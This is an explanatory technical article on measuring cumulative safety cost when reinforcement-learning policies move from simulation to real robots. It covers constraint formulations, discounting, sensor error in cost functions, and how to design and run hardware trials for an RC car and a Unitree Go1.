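# Evaluating safe reinforcement learning on real robots: measuring cumulative cost on hardware and comparing it with simulation

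## What is being measured: cost, budget and the two worlds

Reinforcement learning is a way of programming a machine by trial and error. A designer defines a reward, a number that goes up when the machine does its job well, and a learning algorithm runs the machine repeatedly, changing its behaviour to increase the reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the robot's observations to its next action and is usually a neural network. Engineers use the method for legged robots, drones and small vehicles, and they do most of the training in simulation, where a fall or a crash breaks nothing. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm that the policy must stay within while it collects reward. Engineers check this limit in the simulator, but they need it to hold on the real robot.

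*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for a remote-controlled car in simulation and then used it to drive the car on a real floor. The car has to reach a fixed goal inside a rectangular arena with three round obstacles. At each time step the policy receives the car's position, heading and speed, and chooses a steering angle and a throttle setting. Getting closer to the goal earns reward. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the arena incurs cost, a separate number for unsafe behaviour. In the experiment, the cost of a collision scaled with the car's kinetic energy. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example here instead assigns a cost of 1 to each time step in contact with an obstacle and 0 to every other step.

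The standard mathematical frame for this is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action (the dynamics), a distribution of starting states, a reward r and a cost c. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The task is to find the policy π that

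maximises J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d.

Here t counts time steps, and E is the average over any randomness in where the car starts, how the wheels slip, and how the policy chooses actions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. C(π) is the expected cumulative cost, and d is the cost budget.

Safe reinforcement learning often keeps cost separate from reward because, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty for collisions will produce a given level of safety. Too small a penalty gives a reckless policy, and too large a penalty may give one that learns nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release post for the same work, gives the example of a self-driving car for which one chooses an acceptable collision rate first, then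 lets training raise the penalty until the car meets it. Many algorithms do this by subtracting λ(C − d) from the objective, where C is the policy's cumulative cost, d is the budget and λ is the penalty per unit of cost. They raise λ while the policy is over budget and lower it while the policy is under.

Results from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a recent simulated benchmark, support the objection. *CRAX* set a cost budget of 25 per run and trained one method with a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost. On a navigation task, the method ended at a cost of 10.2, well within the budget, and gave up reward it could have earned. On a task where the robot pushes a block, the same penalty left the cost at 150.8, six times the budget. The version with an adjustable penalty ended at 24.9 on the navigation task and 17.6 on the pushing task.

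### What an average permits

The constraint limits an average over runs, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash in some of them. For example, suppose two policies for the car have a budget of 25 with no discounting. One brushes an obstacle for 25 steps in every run. The other drives cleanly in nine runs out of ten and wedges the car against an obstacle for 250 steps in the tenth. Both have an expected cost of 25, so both satisfy the constraint.

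A limit can also depend on how cost varies between runs. A chance constraint caps the probability that a run contains any violation. A tail constraint caps the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. An almost-sure constraint requires each run to stay within the budget with probability 1.

| Requirement | Scraping policy | Jamming policy |
|---|---|---|
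| Expected cost at most 25 | met (25) | met (25) |
| Contact in at most 10% of runs | broken (100%) | met (10%) |
| Mean cost of the worst tenth of runs at most 25 | met (25) | broken (250) |
| Cost at most 25 in every run | met | broken |

The expected cost does not show which policy is safer, because that depends on the damage a contact does. The jamming policy is safer if even a light scrape ruins the bodywork, but less safe if scrapes are harmless and the motor burns out after a few seconds of pushing against a wall.

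Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common formulations, including versions that apply at every single time step, and worked out how they relate. One inequality from the survey is handy for reading hardware results:

P(any violation in a run) ≤ E[number of violating steps in a run].

The probability of a violation is at most the expected number of violating steps, because any run that contains a violation has at least one such step. An engineer who can tolerate contact in 5% of runs could therefore stay within that limit by setting an undiscounted budget of 0.05. The bound can be very conservative. The jamming policy has a 10% chance of contact and an expected count of 25, so the bound overstates its risk 250-fold. A budget of 25 steps gives no guarantee about the probability of contact, since every probability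 is at most 1.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for robots in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that many requirements in robotics are naturally probabilities, such as the chance of hitting an obstacle during a run. A suitable choice of cost can make an expected-cost limit imply the probability limit, but the two are not equivalent. Their formulation covers both by averaging a function of the whole run. This function is the sum of the step costs for a cumulative constraint, and a flag that records whether the whole run stayed safe for a probability constraint. Anyone who has logged the cost at each step of a hardware run can compute both, so there is little excuse for reporting a mean cost without the share of runs that contained a violation.

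The expected-cost form is still the most widely adopted approach in the field, according to Tomilin and colleagues, partly because it is convenient. Wachi and colleagues explain that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so an algorithm can put a weight on the cost, combine it with the reward, and optimise the total with ordinary methods. Chance constraints over a whole run are much harder to optimise directly, and most work on them relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

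### Discounted and plain sums

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a violation has weight 1 at step 0, 0.37 at step 100, and 0.0066 at step 500. The simplest robot in CRAX takes a step every 0.008 seconds, so a collision four seconds into its run has less than a hundredth of the weight of a collision at the start.

Discounting can reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose one policy touches an obstacle only during the first 10 steps, while another touches nothing for 500 steps and then touches an obstacle for 200. At a cost of 1 per step of contact, their plain sums are 10 and 200, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the sums are about 9.6 and 0.57.

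The discounted sum can be read as a physical quantity, the expected total cost of a run of random length. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), which rewrites chance constraints as cumulative costs, notes that the discounted and finite-run versions agree when the length of the run follows a geometric distribution. If the run ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, the chance that step t happens is γᵗ, so the expected plain sum equals the discounted one. For γ = 0.99, such runs last 100 steps on average. This may be a fair description of some deployments, but it is a poor one for a car that always drives for 1,000 steps and meets its obstacles near the end.

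The budget d also changes meaning when the cost is discounted. If a policy violates the limit at a steady rate throughout a run of 1,000 steps, a discounted budget of 25 allows violations on a quarter of the steps, because the discount weights add up to about 100. A plain budget of 25 allows them on one step in forty, which is ten times stricter.

Published work uses both plain and discounted sums. Ray and colleagues defined their constraint as a plain sum over a finite run and measured that sum. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint with a discount and train with γ = 0.99, but they report plain sums over runs of 200 to 2,000 steps and call a policy safe when that sum stays below 25. This mismatch has limited effect because their methods with an adjustable penalty compare cost per step with 25 divided by the length of the run, which is equivalent to comparing the plain sum with 25.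 A hardware report may well give a plain sum, since that is what adding up the logged costs produces. If that sum is compared with a discounted figure from training, the two are different quantities, and the gap between them can't be used to judge the simulator.

### The simulator and the robot

A simulator is a program that computes the robot's next state from its current state and action. As and colleagues write the simulated dynamics as p̂ and the real dynamics as p*, and they assume that the states, actions, reward, cost and starting distribution are the same in both worlds. A policy then has two expected cumulative costs, the simulated cost (C under p̂) and the hardware cost (C under p*). The cost gap is the hardware cost minus the simulated cost, so a positive gap means that the simulator underestimated the cost. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the two dynamics. It is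 one cause of the cost gap, but a simulator can model the tyres badly and still give the right cost for a slow policy that never comes near an obstacle.

Nobody knows the real friction or motor strength exactly, so engineers often use domain randomisation. They draw the physical parameters at random, build a simulated environment from each draw, and train one policy across all of them. For the racing car, one of these parameters governed the throttle, and its standard range was 0.4 to 0.6. The constraint limits the cost averaged over both the draws and the runs, so a policy can pass while exceeding the budget in some of the simulated cars, just as the jamming policy passes while wrecking one run in ten.

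Zero-shot transfer means running the simulation-trained policy on the robot without training it on any hardware data. On their conference slides, As and colleagues state the goal as meeting the real budget "only by interacting with simulated environments". This restriction applies to training, so hardware data can still influence which policy is chosen. As and colleagues advise starting with a large safety penalty and lowering it over successive tests on the real robot. The first deployment is fully zero-shot. A policy from a later test has still never trained on hardware data, but someone chose it using hardware results.

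A sim-to-sim test replaces the robot with a second simulator. For the car, As and colleagues trained on a simplified model that ignores the interaction between tyre and ground, then tested on a more detailed one with tyre forces and motor dynamics. For other tasks, they varied something in testing that they had held fixed in training, such as the length of the pole in a pole-balancing problem. Researchers can easily compute the cost in both simulators over as many runs as they like, so they can measure the cost gap precisely. However, the experimenter decides how the second simulator differs from the first, and a real robot may differ in some way that nobody thought to include.

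Most published results in safe reinforcement learning come from simulators alone. One reason is that agents try dangerous things while they learn, which, as Ray and colleagues pointed out, matters little in a simulator but could be catastrophic outside one. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, gave researchers 18 simulated environments with safety constraints and nine without. A robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Ray and colleagues also expected training to move into the real world as tasks became too complex to simulate well.

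Safety benchmarks still run in simulation. Tomilin and colleagues compare CRAX, their June 2026 benchmark, with seven earlier ones, all simulated. CRAX has eight tasks and implementations of seven safe-learning methods, and it runs on graphics processors. They advertise training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks that use ordinary processors. They measured a peak number of simulated steps per second 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used of these. Each training run took 500 million steps, and the full evaluation needed hundreds of runs, which took two weeks on one graphics processor. At 0.008 seconds a step, one run on a physical robot would take 46 days of uninterrupted driving. Simulation also makes it easier to test the final policies many times. Tomilin and colleagues averaged each policy's cost over 128 runs, whereas As and colleagues had five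 hardware trials per policy for the car and ten for their four-legged robot.

So the figure that researchers usually have is the simulated cost, and the figure that matters for the robot is the hardware cost. If the simulated cost is at most d, what follows for the hardware cost? On its own, nothing. By definition,

hardware cost = simulated cost + cost gap,

so the robot stays within budget exactly when the cost gap is no larger than d minus the simulated cost. That difference is the slack, and constrained training tends to use it up, because more reward is usually available to a policy that spends its whole budget. The CRAX results show how thoroughly this happens. On the easiest level of the navigation task, five of the seven safe-learning methods finished with a cost between 24.8 and 25.2 against the budget of 25. By the usual standard these are good results, since the methods took as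 much reward as the limit allowed. Carried over to a robot, they would leave almost no room for a simulator that is even slightly too optimistic. As and colleagues ran into this on both of their robots, where policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation and broke it on hardware.

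## Choosing a cost the robot's sensors can measure

A simulator stores the robot's exact position, speed and contacts at every step, so a program can compute the cost exactly. On a real robot, the same program has to use sensor readings. Even if the cost function is the same in simulation and on hardware, which As and colleagues assume, the program on hardware has only an estimate of the state, and errors in that estimate change the cost it computes. These errors become part of the gap between simulated and hardware cost, where they can't be distinguished from faults in the simulator's physics.

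Some costs that are easy to compute in simulation would be hard to measure on hardware. In one of As and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot drives to a goal among vases that it can push around. It incurs a cost of 1 for touching a vase, 1 if a vase then moves faster than a set speed, and 1 for being inside a hazard zone. A physical version would need a tracking marker on every vase and a way to detect light contact. The costs for their two real robots need only the car's position and speed and the four-legged robot's joint angles.

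### The two cost functions

The race car's cost at time step t is

cₜ = Σᵢ 1[‖xₜ − pᵢ‖ < ρᵢ] · Eₜ + 1[xₜ is outside the arena].

Here xₜ is the car's position on the floor, pᵢ and ρᵢ are the centre and radius of obstacle i, and Eₜ is the car's kinetic energy, ½mv². 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. As and colleagues used kinetic energy to imitate a plastic collision, in which the car does not bounce and its energy goes into bending and crushing things. Hitting an obstacle at speed therefore incurs a higher cost than nudging it.

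Suppose the car has a mass of 2 kg, so its kinetic energy in joules is the square of its speed in metres per second. A step inside an obstacle's radius then costs 9 at 3 m/s and 0.25 at 0.5 m/s, while a step outside the arena costs 1 at any speed. Because the formula adds joules to a plain count, the choice of energy unit determines how bad a collision is compared with leaving the arena. For this car, the two cost the same per step at 1 m/s, so a policy that can't avoid both would do better to hit an obstacle below that speed than to leave the arena. A car that has stopped against an obstacle has no kinetic energy and incurs no cost, even if its motor is still pushing.

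The other robot is the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. As and colleagues trained it in an environment from *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of simulated robot tasks, where it learns to follow commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Large joint movements can make the legs collide with each other before any joint reaches its mechanical limit, which can cause a fall or serious damage. As and colleagues therefore set the cost to 1 at each step where any joint is in the outer part of its range, and to 0 otherwise. They chose joint positions because the real robot measures them accurately, without filtering or indirect estimates.

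This cost can be measured reliably, but it is only a proxy for the harm. Leg collisions depend on several joint angles together, so a joint can pass its soft limit without touching anything, and legs might still collide with every joint inside its own limit. A robot that topples over with its joints in mid-range incurs no cost. As and colleagues describe the cost as the number of joint violations, but their formula assigns the same cost whether one joint or all twelve are outside their limits, so the sum over a run is the number of steps with any violation. The car's cost is closer to the actual damage, but it depends on speed, which the motion-capture cameras do not measure directly.

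### The joint-limit formula and the knee

As printed, the Go1's formula gives a cost of 1 when a joint angle q satisfies q > 0.75·q_max or q < 0.75·q_min. According to As and colleagues, the factor of 0.75 marks off the outermost 25% of the joint's range. This matches the formula if the range is symmetric about zero. But multiplying a limit by 0.75 moves it towards zero, so if the range excludes zero, one of the limits moves outside the range.

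The Go1's knee has such a range, according to the copy of the robot's model in the MotrixSim simulator's documentation. The table shows, in radians, the result of the printed formula for each range in that file, alongside the middle 75% of the range.

| Joint | Full range | Limits times 0.75 | Middle 75% of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abduction (leg swings sideways) | −0.863 to 0.863 | −0.647 to 0.647 | −0.647 to 0.647 |
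| Hip | −0.686 to 4.501 | −0.515 to 3.376 | −0.038 to 3.853 |
| Knee | −2.818 to −0.888 | −2.114 to −0.666 | −2.577 to −1.129 |

The knee's upper soft limit, −0.666 radians, lies beyond its mechanical limit of −0.888. The joint can never reach the soft limit, so the leg can straighten to its stop without incurring cost. At the folded end, the cost starts 0.70 radians before the stop, more than a third of the joint's range. The hip's range includes zero, but its margins are 1.13 radians at one end and 0.17 at the other. A joint that moved only between 2.0 and 2.5 radians would incur cost at every position, since 0.75 × 2.5 is below 2.0.

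Measuring from the middle of the range fixes this. The soft limits become q_mid ± 0.75·(q_max − q_min)/2, which gives the last column of the table. Another option is a fixed margin at each end. *Joint limits*, a documentation page for the open-source robotics software ROS, describes a cost that is zero until the joint comes within a margin ε of either limit, then grows in size with the distance past that point. The cost is negative at the lower end, so anyone summing it over a run should take its absolute value first.

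The code released by As and colleagues determines what the robot's cost was, so anyone repeating the experiment should take the soft limits from it. If the code does follow the printed formula, the comparison between simulator and robot is still valid, because the same limits apply in both, but the cost would have little to do with over-straightened knees.

### From motion capture to kinetic energy

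A motion-capture system uses fixed cameras to measure the car's position and orientation. To estimate velocity, As and colleagues used a first-order low-pass filter. The obstacles and the goal stay in known places, so the car's position, orientation and velocity are enough to compute the cost.

A common version of such a filter works like this. At each reading k, the program divides the change in position by the time Δt since the last reading, then blends the result with its previous estimate:

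v̂ₖ = α·v̂ₖ₋₁ + (1 − α)·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)/Δt, with α = exp(−Δt/τ).

The time constant τ sets how heavily the filter smooths. Smoothing is necessary because dividing the change in position by a short time magnifies small position errors. If each position along a line has a random error of about 1 mm, the raw speed at 50 readings a second has an error of about 0.07 m/s. A filter with τ = 0.05 s reduces that to roughly 0.02 m/s.

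The drawback is that the filtered speed lags the true speed by about τ when the speed changes steadily. If a car brakes at 4 m/s² and τ = 0.05 s, the reading is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 m/s too high. At a true speed of 2 m/s, the reading is 2.2 m/s, and because energy is proportional to the square of speed, the calculated energy is 21% too high (1.1² = 1.21). If the car accelerates at the same rate, the reading is 1.8 m/s, which is 10% too low, and the energy is 19% too low. A calibration fault that made all distances 10% too short would also lower the energy by 19%, but throughout the run, not only during acceleration.

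Lag can therefore bias a comparison between policies. It makes a policy that brakes near an obstacle look more dangerous than it is, and one that accelerates past the obstacle look safer than it is.

The largest error comes right after a real impact. Suppose the car hits something at 2 m/s and stops immediately. With the same filter at 50 readings a second, the computed energy over the next three steps is 45%, 20% and 9% of the impact energy, even though the car is standing still. Over all the steps after the impact, this false cost adds up to about 80% of the impact energy.

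Recomputing the speed after the trial removes most of the lag in the speed estimate, because later positions are then available. The speed can be calculated by subtracting the previous position from the next one and dividing by 2Δt, or by running the filter forwards and then backwards so that the two lags cancel. This corrects the cost but doesn't change how the robot drove during the trial. If the robot collided because the policy was acting on a lagging speed and braked late, the collision still counts towards the hardware cost.

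### Steps, seconds and events

A cost summed over time steps depends on the number of steps per second. A car crossing a 0.3 m zone at 3 m/s spends 0.1 s inside it. With a cost of 1 per step, the crossing adds 5 to the total at 50 Hz and 2 at 20 Hz. If the simulator ran at 50 Hz and the motion-capture log at 20 Hz, the hardware cost would be 60% below the simulated cost for the same drive.

Multiplying each step's cost by Δt fixes this by turning the sum into a cost in seconds. Both logs then give 0.1 s. The budget needs the same conversion, so 25 steps at 50 Hz becomes 0.5 s. The effect of a per-step discount factor also depends on the control rate. A factor of 0.99 leaves a weight of 0.61 after one second at 50 Hz but 0.82 at 20 Hz. Matching the 50 Hz discounting at 20 Hz requires a factor of 0.99^2.5, or about 0.975.

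A log can still miss very short violations. A car that travels 3 cm through the edge of a zone at 3 m/s is inside for 0.01 s. A 20 Hz log has a one in five chance of catching this, and records it as 0.05 s when it does. These errors cancel on average, so the mean time in violation is right, but the share of runs with any violation is too low because four in five such runs appear to have none. Checking whether a straight line between successive positions crosses the zone recovers most of the missing contacts.

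The alternative is to count each entry into a zone as one event, however long the car stays there, so the crossing has a cost of 1 at either sampling rate. The engineer then has to decide when one event ends and another begins. A car that rattles along the side of a tyre might produce one event or ten, depending on how long contact must be broken before the next contact counts as new.

### Readings near a threshold

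A small error in measured position can switch a cost on or off. Suppose a joint rests inside its soft limit by one standard deviation of the random error in its position reading. If the errors are normally distributed and independent from step to step, about 16% of readings will fall past the limit. With a cost of 1 for each such reading, a 1,000-step run with no actual violations would get a total cost of about 160.

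A policy trained on exact readings can learn to stay just inside the limit, and then most of the errors add cost. Missed violations would balance the false ones if the robot spent as much time just outside the limit as just inside it. Setting two thresholds helps. The cost switches on only when the reading is past the limit by a few times the noise, and it switches off once the reading is back inside the limit. The joint in the example would then almost never incur cost. However, the program misses real violations shallower than the extra margin, and the simulated cost has to follow the same rule.

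An offset doesn't average out in this way. Suppose an obstacle zone has a radius of 0.30 m and a 2 kg car just misses it, passing with its centre 0.30 m from the middle of the zone. If the obstacle's recorded position is 1 cm too close to the car's path, the computed path cuts through 15 cm of the zone. At 3 m/s and 50 Hz, that is two or three steps at a cost of 9 each, which adds about 23 to the car's total. More trials would not reveal the error, since every trial would contain it.

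The radius also has to allow for the size of the car, because the cost formula treats the car as a point. Suppose a tyre has a radius of 0.15 m and the car extends 0.20 m forwards and 0.10 m sideways from its centre. The car then touches the tyre when its centre is 0.35 m away head-on or 0.25 m away from the side. If the radius in the formula were 0.15 m, the centre of the car could never get inside it, and every real crash would have zero cost. With a radius of 0.35 m, the formula would count a collision when the car passed beside the tyre at 0.30 m without touching it. A more exact cost would test the car's rectangular outline against the tyre, which is possible because the cameras also measure orientation.

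### Virtual and solid obstacles

A virtual obstacle exists only as coordinates in the cost program, so the car can drive through it unharmed while incurring cost at every step. The simulated car probably does much the same, because As and colleagues trained it on a bicycle model, which reduces a car to one front and one rear wheel and has no collisions unless a programmer adds them.

On hardware, As and colleagues used tyres as obstacles, which stop the car or knock it sideways. Suppose the 2 kg car reaches the obstacle zone at 3 m/s both in simulation and on hardware. The simulated car drives through 0.3 m of the zone and incurs a cost of 9 at each of five steps, for a total of 45. If the real car stops within one step, it incurs the cost of 9 only once. The cost gap for this collision is −36, which makes the simulator seem pessimistic even though both cars reached the obstacle at the same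 speed.

Solid obstacles can also move. The measurements by As and colleagues give the full state only because the obstacles stay where the program expects them. If the car shoves a tyre half a metre, the program still computes cost from the tyre's old position. A marker on each tyre would solve this, as would ending the trial at first contact, provided that the simulated run ends there too.

Leaving the arena causes a similar mismatch. A simulated car that leaves at step 600 of a 1,000-step run and never returns incurs a cost of 400. On hardware, someone will probably stop the car within a few steps, so the cost will be about 10.

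Virtual obstacles avoid most of this and prevent damage to the car, which makes them a good choice for early trials. They give a fair measure of how often the car would hit something and how fast it would be going. They can't show what would happen after the impact, such as the car bouncing off one tyre into the next.

### Should a hard hit cost more?

The Go1's cost is an indicator, either 1 or 0 at each step, while the car's obstacle cost is weighted by severity. We can see the difference by imagining the 2 kg car crossing a 0.3 m virtual zone, once fast and once slowly, with 50 readings a second.

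| What is counted | Crossing at 3 m/s | Crossing at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Steps inside the zone | 5 | 30 |
| Energy summed over those steps | 45 | 7.5 |
| Entries into the zone | 1 | 1 |
| Energy at entry | 9 | 0.25 |

With an indicator cost, the slow crossing has six times the cost of the fast one, because the slow car spends longer in the zone. A policy could therefore lower its cost by speeding up through obstacles. Weighting each step by kinetic energy gives the fast crossing the higher cost, which supports As and colleagues' choice for the car. The weighted total is proportional to speed, because the car spends L/(vΔt) steps in a zone of length L, and ½mv² × L/(vΔt) = ½mvL/Δt. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the cost, although it quadruples the energy of the impact.

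If the damage comes from the impact, the energy at entry is the better measure. It barely depends on the sampling rate or on what the car does afterwards, so it is the same for a virtual obstacle and a solid one. If the damage builds up over time, as when a motor overheats or a panel scrapes along a wall, time in contact is more useful.

Indicator costs do have practical advantages. An indicator cost for the car would need only its position, so a 10% error in speed would not matter. The cost of a run can't exceed the number of steps, and a known maximum helps when there are only a few trials to estimate from. The expected cost is also the expected number of violating steps, which is an upper limit on the probability of any violation, according to an inequality in Wachi and colleagues' survey. This limit can fail if the cost is weighted by energy. If the 2 kg car touches an obstacle for one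 step at 0.2 m/s in every run, its expected cost is 0.04, yet it makes contact in 100% of runs.

An engineer can report more than one cost. The budget applies to the cost used in training, so that cost determines whether the policy is within budget. The same logs can also give the number of contacts and the speed of each. For a fair comparison with the simulator, the engineer has to compute all of these from the simulated runs too, using the same formulas.

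### Harm that the cost leaves out

On their project page, As and colleagues mention falling and overusing the motors as examples of what can go wrong when a policy moves to a real robot. Neither of their cost functions directly measures falls or motor overuse. The Go1 could overheat its motors while every joint stays in mid-range, and the car could wear out its gears without going near a tyre.

When a robot can't measure a quantity directly, another logged quantity can sometimes replace it. For example, the heat produced in a motor's windings rises with the square of the current, which many motor controllers report. If a simulator computes motor torque, it can be used to estimate the current, since the two are roughly proportional in common electric motors. Evaluators can then define a heating cost both on the robot and in simulation, and give it its own budget.

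Worn gear teeth, loose screws and hairline cracks usually leave no such trace, so somebody has to inspect the robot between trials and record any damage. It is better to report this damage alongside the hardware cost than to include it, because it has no counterpart in simulation and the two costs would no longer be comparable. The damage still matters for the decision to deploy, since a policy can stay within its cost budget for ten trials and leave the robot with a cracked leg.

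### Checks before the first trial

Most of the mistakes described above are cheap to find before the policy ever drives the robot.

- Leave the car standing still inside an obstacle zone for a minute. Its energy cost should be close to zero, and whatever remains comes from noise in the speed estimate. Then place it just outside the zone and see how often the cost flickers on.
- With the motors off, push the car along a measured line through a zone and work out the expected cost by hand. This tests the obstacle's position, the radius, the distance scale and the time step together.
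- Support the Go1 off the ground with its motors off, and move each joint slowly to both ends of its range. The cost should switch on at the intended angle at each end. A knee that reaches its straight stop at no cost gives away the formula error within seconds.
- Feed a recorded simulator run into the hardware cost program. The result should match the simulator's own figure. If training added any extra penalty to the cost, leave it out of both.
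- Degrade that same run by resampling it to the sensors' rate, adding position noise and passing the speed through the filter. The change in cost estimates how much of a later cost gap could come from measurement alone. If the cost rises from 20 to 24, a gap of 4 on hardware is no evidence against the simulator's physics.

The log of each trial should include the raw readings with their time stamps: positions and orientations from the cameras, joint angles, actions, and motor currents where the robot reports them. If the log contains only the cost, errors in it can't be corrected later. With the raw data, an engineer can recompute the cost offline, without filter lag, and compare it with the cost the robot computed during the trial. A large difference means that one of the two programs is wrong or that the filter affects the cost more than expected.

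Motion capture can lose the car when something hides its markers, which may well happen next to an obstacle or when the car rolls over. If the program records those steps as zero cost, the hardware cost will be too low in the most dangerous situations. It is safer to mark the steps as unknown and compute the total twice, once with their cost set to zero and once with it set to the highest plausible value. If both totals are on the same side of the budget, the missing readings don't affect whether the run stayed within it.

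The radii, soft limits, filter settings and rules for separating events should be final before anyone sees a result. Changing an obstacle's radius by a centimetre can add or remove a cost of 23, as in the near miss above, which is enough to put a policy over or under its budget.

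## Running the trials and estimating cost from few of them

The hardware cost is an average over all the runs a policy might make, but engineers usually have to estimate it from five or ten. Some of the error comes from how they conduct the trials. If every trial starts with a full battery, the result holds only for full batteries, and more trials of the same kind don't help. The rest of the error is due to chance. A policy that crashes in one run out of ten on average will often complete five runs without a crash. A written protocol helps prevent the first kind of error, and a confidence limit accounts for the second.

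### The protocol, step by step

The engineer first freezes the policy's network weights and everything else that affects the actions, such as the observation scaling, the speed filter, the control rate and any safety layer that can override a command. Many learned policies output a probability distribution over actions. The robot can either sample from this distribution or always take its mean, as long as the simulated runs do the same.

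Differences in start states and commands can also distort a comparison between policies. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five arrangements of the shirt, running each policy five times per arrangement. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. Their overall success rates were close, at 72% and 80%. An evaluator who happened to give one policy the easy arrangements and the other the hard ones would have found a large difference that does not exist.

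The choice of starting conditions also determines what the result applies to. As and colleagues began every car trial from roughly the same position, so they measured the cost from that position. They gave every Go1 policy the same sequences of velocity commands. To support a broader claim, an engineer can randomly sample starts from the conditions the robot will meet in use, then run every policy from those same starts.

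The run length on hardware has to match the one used to set the budget and compute the simulated cost. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm on insertion tasks and set the time limit for each task at about three times the median successful run. On one task they began with a limit of 400 steps, then let the operator decide when to stop, and finally settled on 600. They treat completion times on that task as comparable only after the last change. Cumulative costs are also hard to compare across different time limits, because a longer run has more time to accumulate cost.

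The engineer also writes down when an operator may end a run, what counts as a violation, and how many trials there will be. Kress-Gazit and colleagues show how vague criteria fail. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the run a failure and one a success. They recommend that the behaviour's designer write the criteria and someone else score the runs.

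An evaluation of several policies should alternate between them in random order within one session. Ankile and colleagues had the operator place the objects once, then run every policy from that placement under anonymous labels, which they reshuffled for each new placement. They matched labels to policies only after the session. Hiding the policies' identities is especially useful in safety trials because an operator who knows which policy is supposed to be less safe will probably press the stop button sooner.

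Besides the raw readings, the log should include the battery voltage, motor temperatures, trial order, video and the reason for every stop. If the engineer discards a trial, perhaps because the cameras failed, it stays in the log with an explanation. Between trials, someone puts the obstacles back on their marks, moves the robot to its next starting position, inspects it for damage and brings the battery and motors back to the agreed condition.

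### Batteries, tyres and warm motors

A robot changes during a session. As the battery drains, its voltage falls, and the same throttle setting gives less acceleration. Worn tyres grip less, so a car slides wider in turns. The resistance of copper windings rises about 0.4% per degree of warming, so a hot motor draws less current from the same voltage, and a legged robot may recover more weakly from a stumble. The policy that runs first gets fresh tyres and cool motors. It also gets a full battery, which usually helps but can hurt when the extra speed raises the cost of collisions.

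Suppose two identical policies get ten trials each, and wear adds 0.5 to the expected cost with every trial. If one policy runs in trials 1 to 10 and the other in trials 11 to 20, the second policy's expected average cost per trial is 5 higher. Strict alternation reduces this difference to 0.5. If the engineer instead groups the trials into pairs and tosses a coin to decide which policy goes first in each, the difference due to wear averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.16.

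Alternating between the policies makes the comparison fair, but tyre wear still affects both results. In this example, both policies' mean costs are about 4.75 higher than on fresh tyres, which could push either policy over its budget. Whether that increase is an error depends on how the owner will use the robot. If it will drive on worn tyres, trials on worn tyres give the better estimate.

Conditions can change even more between sessions. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs, then failed all eight runs from the same starting states after someone reorganised the lab. If its success rate had still been 65%, the probability of eight failures in a row would have been about 0.0002. They noticed the change because they had kept the starting states the same. Repeating a few trials of an old policy at the beginning of each session takes little effort and can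 catch such a shift.

### Runs that end early

A robot stops accumulating cost once it falls over, which can make a bad policy look good. On the Go1, each step with a joint outside its soft limits has a cost of 1. Suppose a trial lasts 1,000 steps at 50 Hz, or 20 seconds. A steady policy finishes the trial with violations on 30 steps, for a total cost of 30. A clumsy policy has violations on 20 steps and falls at step 200, so its total cost is only 20.

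| Measure | Steady policy | Clumsy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the log | 30 | 20 |
| Cost with 1 added for every step after the fall | 30 | 820 |
| Cost per second of running | 1.5 | 5 |
| Falls | 0 | 1 |

When As and colleagues compared their method on the Go1 with RAMU, an earlier method that trains in a single simulated environment, the RAMU policies followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. A plain sum of joint violations over those trials would mostly measure how soon the robot fell.

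Assigning the maximum cost to the missing steps gives an upper bound on the cost of the full run, as a single number that an engineer can compare with the budget. However, one fall at step 200 adds 80 to the average of ten trials, so falls soon outweigh the joint violations. The method works even less well for a cost without a natural maximum. For the 2 kg car, a top speed of 3 m/s would imply a maximum of 9 per step inside an obstacle zone, and a stop with 800 steps left would add 7,200 to that trial's cost.

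Cost per second corrects for the length of the run but ignores falls. A robot that collapses after half a second without a joint violation scores zero, the best possible result. The average over several runs can also be computed in two ways. Suppose nine full 20-second runs cost 30 each and a tenth ends after 4 seconds at a cost of 20. Total cost divided by total time is 1.58 per second, while the average of the ten separate rates is 1.85. Dividing the totals gives less weight to short runs, which are often the bad ones.

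Operator stops also bias the measured cost, because they tend to come just before the cost would have risen. If someone grabs the remote control before every crash, the car's recorded cost is zero. But Ankile and colleagues point out that operators often step in during runs that would have succeeded, so counting every intervention as a failure makes the policy look worse than it is. In their own tests, they count an early stop as a failure only if the operator records that the robot could not have recovered.

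The best option is to report stops and falls separately, next to the logged cost, and to set a separate limit for falls. A fall is a harm in itself, and no conversion of falls into joint violations will be very convincing. Adding the maximum to the logged cost still gives a useful upper bound, as it does for steps that the cameras missed. Whichever method the engineer chooses, the simulated runs need the same treatment, since many simulators also end a run when the robot falls.

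### Penalty points in robot air hockey

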